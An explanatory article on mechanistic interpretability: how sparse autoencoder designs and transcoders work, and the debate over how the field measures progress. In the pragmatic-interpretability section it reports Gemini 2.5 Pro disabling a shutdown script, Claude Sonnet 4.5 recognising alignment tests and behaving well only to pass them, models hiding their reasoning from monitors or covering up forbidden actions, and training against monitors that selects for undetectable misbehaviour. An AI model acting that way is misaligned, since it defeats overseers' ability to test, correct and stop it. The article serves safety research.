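# Why interpretability methods go out of date quickly and how their progress is measured

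## How sparse dictionaries and circuits work, and how each version replaced the last

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. It is needed because developers design a training process that sets billions of numbers (the weights) that nobody chose or can simply read. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for explanations in the network's internal computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

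For the first step, researchers since 2023 have mainly used the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the internal numbers of the network being studied as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Between October 2023 and March 2025, the field went through six main SAE designs, each fixing a problem in earlier ones.

### Activations, features and superposition

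A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The layers contain two kinds of component, and both add their results to this stream. Attention heads move information from one token to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function that suppresses the negative ones, and multiplies by a second matrix. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one place in the model for one piece of input. Even in a small model, it may be 768 numbers long.

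A neuron is one position in an MLP's list. Early work tried to interpret neurons one at a time, but this worked poorly in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

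Interpretability researchers would rather work with features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script". They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction among the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and that an activation lies further along that direction when the feature is stronger. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", or one close to it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They say they cannot define a feature to their own satisfaction, but offer three working definitions and advise against settling on one too early.

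Elhage and colleagues also set out the superposition hypothesis, the explanation of polysemantic neurons on which most later work rests. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a huge number that are almost at right angles, so a network can fit in many extra features. When one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also looks slightly present, an effect called interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together and a nonlinear function can clip away the small false signals.

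They demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to check by eye. It takes a list x of made-up features, squeezes it into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and attempts to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters chose. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were always present, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. Once the features were sparse, it began to represent more than two. In a larger run with twenty features and about five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs whose directions were exact negatives of each other. Without the ReLU, the same network never represented more features than it had dimensions, at any level of sparsity.

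In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real models but are much less sure that the geometry will. A recent theory textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), keeps the hypothesis with two conditions: features are sparse, and some interference is tolerable. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open question whether the hypothesis is true or only useful, and researchers were still debating this in 2026.

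If the hypothesis is right, it rules out some familiar tools, such as principal component analysis, which summarises data by its main axes of variation and can never return more directions than there are dimensions. Bricken and colleagues first hoped to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. This happens because training favours a polysemantic neuron when it gives a lower loss. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the right token for A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses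 between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7.

The remaining option was to take the model as it is and search for the directions afterwards. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. The goal is to find a long list of directions such that every activation is roughly the sum of a few of them. Recovering thousands of feature strengths from a few hundred neurons is possible only because nearly all of the strengths are zero. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger algorithms, partly because it scales to billions of activations and partly because a very powerful algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use.

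### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list h, whose entries are the latents. The decoder turns h back into an approximation of x:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

Here W_E and W_D are matrices, b_E and b_D are lists of offsets (biases), and f is ReLU in the original version. Each column of W_D is a direction in the model's activation space, so W_D is the dictionary, and h gives the amount of each entry. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature. Many papers also call the latents "features", which is unfortunate because whether a latent matches anything in the model is often the point in dispute. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and training on 8 billion activations. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096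 latents.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following sum small:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x′. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values (their L1 norm) multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. Without a penalty, an SAE with more latents than neurons could copy its input, and researchers would learn nothing from it. Training also has to keep the columns of W_D at length one. Otherwise, making the latents smaller and the columns longer could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

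Suppose a dictionary has four latents for two neurons, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions, and b_D is zero. Let the activation be (2, 0.2), which is a feature of strength 2 along the first direction plus a little interference. Multiplying by the encoder gives 2, 0.2, −2 and −0.2. If b_E is zero, ReLU leaves h = (2, 0.2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, but two latents are active, the second only because of the interference, and with λ = 0.4 the loss is 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88. If every entry of b_E is −0.2 instead, only one latent is active, with h = (1.8, 0, 0, 0) and x′ = (1.8, 0). The reconstruction error rises to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, but the loss falls to 0.08 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.80, so training favors the negative bias.

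L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active at once. It is 1 in the second setting. Explained variance, one of two common measures of reconstruction, compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation. If the average activation here is (0, 0), that guess has a squared error of 2² + 0.2² = 4.04. The SAE's squared error is 0.08, about 2 percent of that, so the explained variance is about 98 percent. In practice, both errors are averaged over a large sample. Many papers instead report the unexplained share, as normalised error or "fraction of variance unexplained".

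Recovered cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction x′ replaces the original activation x. Cross-entropy is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers place the resulting loss on a scale where 100 percent is the loss of the untouched model and 0 percent is the loss with the activation set to zero. If the untouched model has a loss of 3, zeroing the activation raises it to 10, and the reconstruction gives 3.14, then the recovered share is (10 − 3.14) / (10 − 3), or 98 percent. Some papers instead report the increase in loss, here 0.14.

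The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI point out that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss on GPT-4, but GPT-4 running on those reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

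### What a latent stands for

High scores on all of these measures do not establish what any given latent means. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, found none satisfactory, and relied instead on a mixture of measures and a lot of reading. Their main example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active. The latent is inactive on some examples of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent is active instead.

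To check that the model uses this direction, Bricken and colleagues ablated the latent. Ablation means removing a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. They set the latent to zero, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the output changed in a way that fitted their interpretation of the latent. This second technique, called steering, means changing a model's output by adding to or altering its activations. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these latents for being easy to check, so the Arabic latent is good evidence that such latents exist but weak evidence about the typical one.

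A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have chosen beforehand, so it needs labelled examples, while an SAE needs none. Gao and colleagues used probes to test whether an SAE's dictionary contained latents for things that people expect a model to represent. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a language, trained a probe on each latent by itself, and recorded the best result for each task. Latents did better than single entries of the raw residual stream, which were the baseline, the simpler method that a new method has to beat for its result to count. Researchers also use the word more loosely, and "baseline SAE" often just means the 2023 version.

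### Six designs in a year and a half

Because λ trades reconstruction against sparsity, results from a single SAE are weak evidence about its design. Researchers therefore fix the dictionary size, train a series of SAEs at different levels of sparsity, and plot reconstruction quality against L0 as a curve. A claim to be state of the art usually means that the new design's curve lies above the older ones, so it reconstructs better at the same L0 or needs fewer active latents for the same reconstruction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes progress on SAE designs as a string of small comparisons on proxy metrics, with later work building on whichever variant won. Proxy metrics are measurable scores that stand in for the quality researchers care about, and the paper audits those in a suite named SAEBench.

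Two groups developed the L1 version described above at nearly the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, appeared a month before the Anthropic study. Both studies tried to address the problem of polysemantic neurons, and both reported units that were easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues thought the method might one day help researchers list all of a model's features and use that list to guarantee the absence of behaviour such as deception.

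Its best-known fault is shrinkage, which appears in the two-neuron example. The desired answer there is h = (2, 0, 0, 0), with one active latent and a reconstruction error of only 0.04. But its loss is 0.04 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.84, which is worse than the shrunken answer's 0.80. The penalty grows with the size of an active latent, so training systematically underestimates how strong the features are.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a remedy for shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In their encoder, a gate determines which latents are active, a separate calculation determines how strong they are, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate is either open or shut, it provides no useful gradient for training. They therefore penalised the positive part of the score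 that controls the gate, and added a third term to the loss to make those scores good enough to reconstruct the activation by themselves. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs eliminated the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. Because a Gated SAE can take 50 percent more compute to train, they gave the older design a dictionary 50 percent larger. Human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable, with a slight advantage for the Gated ones that could be due to chance.

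In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a version without the penalty. Their TopK function, based on an idea from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. In the example above, k = 1 gives h = (2, 0, 0, 0). Researchers can also set L0 directly instead of adjusting λ by trial and error. Gao and colleagues also wanted to reduce the number of dead latents, dictionary entries that stop being active at all during training. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, only 7 percent were dead. On GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model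 that researchers use for tests, TopK had a better curve than the L1 version and was roughly level with Gated SAEs.

JumpReLU came a month later, from much the same DeepMind team as the Gated version. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, start from the dilemma that the two settings of b_E illustrated: with plain ReLU, one either lets weak false signals through or shaves something off every true one. Their function gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Anything below θ becomes zero and anything above it passes unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 turns (2, 0.2, −2, −0.2) into (2, 0, 0, 0). The loss counts active latents directly:

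loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₀

A small change to a threshold usually doesn't change the number of active features for any one activation, so again there is no slope. The average over many activations does have a slope, which JumpReLU training estimates from the cases that fall close to the threshold. A Gated SAE with shared weights already computes a JumpReLU function, so the two methods differ mainly in their training loss.

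"Jumping Ahead" tested dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three depths of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. In reconstruction fidelity at a given sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs beat Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. The abstract calls this fidelity state-of-the-art, but the discussion calls the design "a mild improvement" on what people were already using. Five raters judged 405 latents and found the three designs similarly interpretable. However, JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over a tenth of all tokens than Gated SAEs did, and latents that common tend to be harder to interpret.

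TopK is inflexible because it gives every activation exactly k latents, however much or little the activation contains. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to the whole batch instead. If a batch has 4,096 activations and k is 32, the function keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch, regardless of which activations they belong to. In their tests, some activations had one active latent and others had more than 80. When the trained SAE is in use, there is no batch to compare against, so it uses a fixed threshold instead. This makes it a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for all latents.

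On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every k tested, but did less harm to the model's predictions only at k = 16. "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" did not test whether people could interpret the latents, and instead argued from the design's similarity to TopK. It also criticized the earlier JumpReLU evaluation for sometimes comparing SAEs of noticeably different sparsity. This happened because JumpReLU's L0 could not be set exactly, so that evaluation used the SAEs closest to the target level.

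Every earlier design after the first had tried to improve the same curve. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) instead addressed faults that optimizing for sparsity causes, and that get worse as dictionaries grow. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a general punctuation latent. In feature composition, "red" and "triangle" merge into "red triangle", because using one active latent instead of two increases sparsity. Feature absorption is the most awkward fault, because the general latent survives but fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily",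 because a separate Lily latent had taken over that case. The Arabic latent's failure to respond to "al-" looks like the same fault.

Their remedy nests several dictionaries inside one another, like the Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full set, and the loss adds up all the errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x′ₘ‖²

where x′ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. (A small extra term deals with dead latents.) Early latents therefore have to be general, and the later ones, which contribute only to the larger reconstructions, can specialise without emptying them. In an artificial dataset with a known tree of features, the standard SAE's parent latent went silent whenever a child feature appeared, while the Matryoshka version's stayed on. On Gemma 2 2B the design showed much less absorption and did better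 at probing and at erasing a chosen concept. Its reconstruction was slightly worse. By the measure that had settled the earlier contests it was a step backwards, and the case for it rested on other measures.

New designs have continued to appear since. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the nested design gets the best or nearly the best results on several tasks, but that separate training runs still do not reliably arrive at the same latents. Some newer designs reuse older parts, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does by getting its sparsity from BatchTopK. The panel of SAEs that Chanin trained for his 2026 audit included standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit versions.

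### Transcoders, crosscoders and circuits

An SAE describes what a network represents at one place, but not how the network computed it. To explain the computation, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that, they propose, carry out one behaviour. Latents are natural parts to build a circuit from, but MLPs make the connections between them hard to describe. A latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes from one input to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on one sentence, in which an early latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. Researchers can't tell from this experiment whether English surnames would also activate the later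 latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their answer is the transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate what a model component computes. The equations are nearly those of an SAE. The difference is in the target, which is the MLP's output, while the input stays the MLP's input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and h again its list of latents. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of an early latent to a later one is a product of two numbers. One is how active the early latent is on this input. The other is the dot product of the early latent's decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction, which depends on the weights alone and is the same for every input. If the early latent has activation 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. To find a circuit, one starts from a latent of interest, ranks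 the earlier latents by contribution, keeps the largest, and repeats the procedure on each of those. Attention heads fit into the same scheme, with each earlier token weighted by how much attention the head pays to it.

The fixed half of the product can be informative by itself. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens in the vocabulary would activate it most and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", without looking at any example text. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE. The difference is too small to rank the two methods, but it suggests that changing the target did not make the latents harder to interpret.

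A transcoder circuit strictly runs through the transcoder, not the MLP it replaces, so its value depends on how closely the two behave alike. This is a question of faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the proposed explanation is left working. Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders by putting them in the MLP's place and measuring how much the model's loss rose. The usual test for a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains.

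Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, allow a wider range of inputs and targets. Sharkey and colleagues explain that one crosscoder can reconstruct the activations of many layers at once, which suits features that a model spreads over several layers. Like SAEs and transcoders, crosscoders reconstruct imperfectly, so some circuit methods add error nodes for whatever the dictionary missed. The totals then match the model's actual activations, but the circuit contains nodes that nobody can interpret.

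By 2025 Anthropic's researchers were drawing attribution graphs, which trace contributions between latents for one specific example. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives the main reason for working one example at a time. When features overlap, some of the weights between them are only a by-product of the overlap, and these interference weights make the circuit hard to read from the weights alone. An attribution graph mostly avoids them, but it explains the model's behaviour on that example only. An account that holds for every input, the main attraction of transcoders in 2024, requires a way to separate the interference from the connections that matter.

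## Three views of what counts as progress

The Matryoshka SAE gave up a little reconstruction accuracy for better results on other measures. Researchers disagree about which results count as progress, for circuit methods as much as for SAEs. Some want to judge methods on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of models, tasks and scoring rules that anyone can use. Others ask whether a method helps with a practical problem, usually one in AI safety. A third group wants a better understanding of how the network works, even if it has no use yet.

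### Shared benchmarks should decide

People who develop a new interpretability method usually also design its test, choosing the models, the tasks, the metric and the older methods to compare it with. These choices differ between groups, so every paper can report an improvement while nobody knows whether the newest method beats the one from three papers ago, or whether the field is making real advances. Aaron Mueller and colleagues made this argument in 2025 when they introduced MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables inside language models.

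The history of SAEs supports the case for fixed benchmarks. New designs have generally won comparisons run by their own developers, and whether BatchTopK or JumpReLU did better depended on the model, the measure and the level of sparsity. If a benchmark had fixed these beforehand, neither team could have chosen them.

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher who started out in linguistics, argues that benchmarks also help unknown groups get attention. If such a group gets a good score with an odd idea, other people have a reason to look at it. Without benchmarks, readers tend to choose among the many new papers by reputation, so popular groups get attention whatever they publish, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions.

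Potts's evidence is the period from May 2024 to March 2025, when, he says, many people used "mechanistic interpretability" to mean SAEs and little else. It began with Golden Gate Claude, in which Anthropic amplified latents related to the Golden Gate Bridge and the model worked the bridge into its answers. Anthropic did not compare this with asking the model to talk about the bridge. In August 2024 Potts objected publicly that SAEs had no record of empirical successes that would justify neglecting the alternatives. Critical evaluations had little effect, he recalls, until influential SAE researchers began to report disappointing results. Opinion then swung too far the other way, and people treated the limits of SAEs as a reason to give up on interpretability as a whole.

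Potts also points out that few later SAE papers credited SPINE, a 2017 paper in which Subramanian and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors with much the same goals as the 2023 studies. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, likewise blames one approach's years of dominance on the community's reverence for a few researchers.

Potts has a stake in this debate. He helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs performed worse than simple baselines, he works on a competing family of methods, and he admits to some sour grapes about the attention Anthropic receives. His account of why opinion changed is also hard to check, but readers can easily confirm that the comparison with prompting is missing, and a benchmark for steering would have required it.

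A common worry about benchmarks is that researchers will refine old ideas for small gains in score instead of trying new ones. Potts shares this worry but thinks the solution is more benchmarks. His group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks a company like Anthropic could easily afford to produce a new variant every week. By comparison, he estimates that the computing for training one large public collection of SAEs, Google DeepMind's GemmaScope, cost over $200,000.

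Zach Furman, another interpretability researcher, raises a problem that more benchmarks would not solve. In most of machine learning, a benchmark compares a model's output with an answer that people already know, such as the object in a photograph or whether a program passes its tests. Researchers can work quickly and carelessly, with weak statistics and half-understood tricks, because bad ideas will fail to raise the score. In interpretability, nobody knows the true account of what a large model computes, so a benchmark has to measure something else, and researchers can improve the score without understanding the model any better. Furman thinks the field adopted the habits of machine learning without the check that makes them tolerable. He says the results include saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input affected the output), studies of single neurons, and SAEs, all of which drew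 great enthusiasm before researchers found in follow-up work that much of the insight was noise or held only in chosen examples.

He illustrates the danger with an experiment from neuroscience. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard tools for studying brains to study the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor whose workings engineers understand completely. In one test, called ablation, they disabled transistors one at a time while the chip ran three video games, and found some transistors that only one of the games needed. A transistor does the same small electrical job whatever program is running, but a neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that one of these transistors was specifically responsible for Donkey Kong. None of the analyses recovered how the chip processes information. The results looked like findings, and Jonas and Kording could tell they were misleading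 only because the chip's design was already known.

One way to measure progress is to test interpretability methods on networks whose algorithms are already known. One of the researchers behind InterpBench, a set of small networks with known circuits, suggested this to Furman. Furman agreed that the work is valuable, but said that researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they instead force it to learn a particular algorithm, he said, they can't be sure that either the training or the algorithm resembles anything in a real model. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a high score on a coding test.

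Another participant in that discussion rejected one possible substitute, a benchmark that scores explanations by how well they predict what a network will do. Running the network already gives perfect predictions, so higher accuracy would add nothing unless people also learned something from the explanation that they would not learn by running the network.

Furman's objection gives more reason to doubt good scores than bad ones. If a method can't find a circuit that somebody planted in a small network, its developers should explain why before they apply it to a large one. The objection also doesn't refute Potts's argument about reputation. In a field without known correct answers, confident and well-known researchers can mislead others for the same reason that benchmarks can.

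### Usefulness should decide

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team would now work directly on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to turn out safely. It included several of the people who developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs. Nanda and colleagues thanked Potts, among others, for making some of these points earlier.

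Nanda and colleagues start with a North Star, their term for a stepping-stone goal that would leave the world better prepared for AGI. One example is being able to find evidence that a model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Researchers can seldom study such a goal directly, because it concerns future models. They therefore pick a proxy task, an objective task on a present-day model that gives quick feedback. Nanda and colleagues suggest testing a proxy task by asking whether success at it would really convince you that you had come closer to the North Star. By that test, they reject reducing an SAE's reconstruction error, because they can't see which goal it would bring closer.

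Once these researchers have a task, they try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, writing the start of its answer for it, training a probe, and steering. They think researchers should build something more complicated only after the standard methods have fallen short. They say they would welcome a highly complex technique, even one from full reverse-engineering, if it demonstrably did better on a task that matters.

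Their first case comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave a day after the post, listed this first among the cases that had influenced him. The work required only a partial understanding of the model, and SAEs did no better at it than plain steering, despite years of effort to extract cleaner directions.

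Their example of starting simple is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro that didn't require looking at the model's activations. While solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, the model was warned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. To find out whether this was a sign of something sinister, the team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let itself be shut down. They then changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time.

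The team changed course because they concluded that they had progressed much more slowly than they could have. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely improving the curve of reconstruction against sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but they could not say what a lower, nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be for SAEs to be useful for a given purpose. By their account, they learned little in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 study about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable representation of any activation. They learned far more once they tried SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were mostly poor. They came to see SAEs as good for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, but weak for studying something already identified. They doubt that they could have confidently reached that conclusion from the curves.

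The tasks Nanda and colleagues have in mind need not be safety products. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal had to work out what it was. Succeeding requires understanding something about the model. For a project that aims to explain a phenomenon, the task can be to make and test a falsifiable prediction. The team also makes room for curiosity, but sets a period for exploration in advance, aims for a good signal within two weeks, and then looks for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. They recommend extending the period no more than once.

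They think most insights into a current model have no direct use for safety, because future systems will differ so much from it. In their view, such work helps mainly by showing which methods can be trusted. They apply this to their own research on how models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. They see its main contribution as evidence that SAEs can discover things, and they consider what it revealed about hallucination less important.

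About a year after the DeepMind post, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to popularise SAEs, made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long worked mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. During 2026 it turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

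Nanda and colleagues argued partly from disappointment with earlier methods, whereas Lindsey's reasons concern how the models have changed. One is that developers may lose their easiest way to supervise a model, which is to read its outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, monitors will have to inspect the models' activations.

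The other reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody has to find out why these things happened and explain it to the public. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation most influenced the decision, and interpretability researchers are well placed to investigate both. The team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training, including work that describes a model at levels other than its smallest components.

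The two announcements are in some tension. Reading the chain of thought solved the Gemini case and is among the first things Nanda and colleagues would try, but Lindsey expects this method to deteriorate. Researchers who follow the same rule of trying the simplest method first could therefore start with the chain of thought in 2025 and with the model's internals in 2027.

The usual objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they make it a target. Nanda and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such thoughts and miss every strategic lie. They advise researchers to look regularly for ways their proxies fail, to test on different data, and to change the task when it no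 longer tracks the North Star.

This is good advice, but it doesn't include a way to notice that a measure has drifted. Normally, people discover this by comparing the measure with the real thing. Here the real thing is the behaviour of models that do not exist yet, so researchers can only compare one proxy with another. The Sonnet 4.5 case already has this problem, because nobody has separately measured how often the model would behave badly if it fully believed the test situations were real. Without that measurement, nobody can say whether 8 percent is too low or too high. The DeepMind post describes the steering as a partial fix. The figure does show that zero was misleading, which may be enough for an audit before release.

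A more serious kind of drift can occur if models adapt. Developers who train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms partly select for bad behaviour that the monitor can't detect. Using the monitor only to choose between training methods slows this but doesn't prevent it. A commenter on a later essay about the ambitious approach argued that this limits how useful any such signal can be. The commenter expected deeper understanding to raise that limit, because developers could then correct a problem at its root, and perhaps also because it would be harder for models to hide.

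Critics also fear that practical tasks will crowd out the search for understanding. Commenting on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, while considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. He thinks a generation of safety researchers has settled for marginal improvements and may forget that fundamental progress is possible, though he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the work he is criticizing. Potts would grant that small wins are the better strategy for someone motivated by safety, but he finds it odd to judge the attempt to reverse-engineer large language models after about four years, when one might have expected it to take 40 or even 400.

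Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come disproportionately from undirected exploration. They disagree among themselves about how much of it to do, and they want part of the field to continue with it. But they argue that the next researcher to choose a project should favor more directed work, because many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work and the field already does more of it than its value justifies. Others in the discussion added that most progress comes from small improvements. The argument about the next researcher was reasonable in December 2025, but it gets weaker each time another large team takes the advice, as Anthropic's now has.

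### Understanding should decide

Within a week of the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's TopK paper, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which the DeepMind team had put aside. He gives two reasons for preferring this goal to quicker benefits.

Gao's first reason is that behaviour is often a poor guide to its causes. He compares this to debugging a program. A programmer who adds commands to print individual values gets a few clues at a time, and often a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program's whole state and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, a scheming model and a confused one may behave identically in every test anybody thinks of, so that only examining their internals would tell them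 apart.

The other reason is that Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models and so wants knowledge that applies beyond them. Developers have some idea of when a safety technique will stop working if they know why it works. Knowing only that it has worked so far is like fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away.

The DeepMind team complained that this kind of research gives no reliable feedback. Gao disagrees. He acknowledges that nobody has a fully precise definition of full understanding, but says the same is true of AGI, and AI developers have made rapid progress with imperfect metrics. He proposes two kinds of test.

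One test is for explanations of features. Suppose someone explains the latent for Arabic script as "active on Arabic text". A person or another model, given only this explanation, reads a passage and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. Researchers then replace the true values with the predictions and let the model carry on. If it performs as well as before, the explanation has captured whatever the model was using. This explanation would wrongly predict activity on the cases of "al-" that the latent misses. One such mistake may be harmless, but an account of a whole layer has to work despite the mistakes in thousands of explanations at once.

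His test for circuits is causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research published in 2022, or some successor to it. An explanation of a circuit implies that many changes inside the network should make no difference. For example, if the explanation is that one component matters only because it registers whether the text is Arabic, replacing its activation on one Arabic sentence with its activation on another should not change the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the explanation permits and measures how much performance drops. This is stricter than removing everything outside the circuit, because it also tests the explanation of the parts inside.

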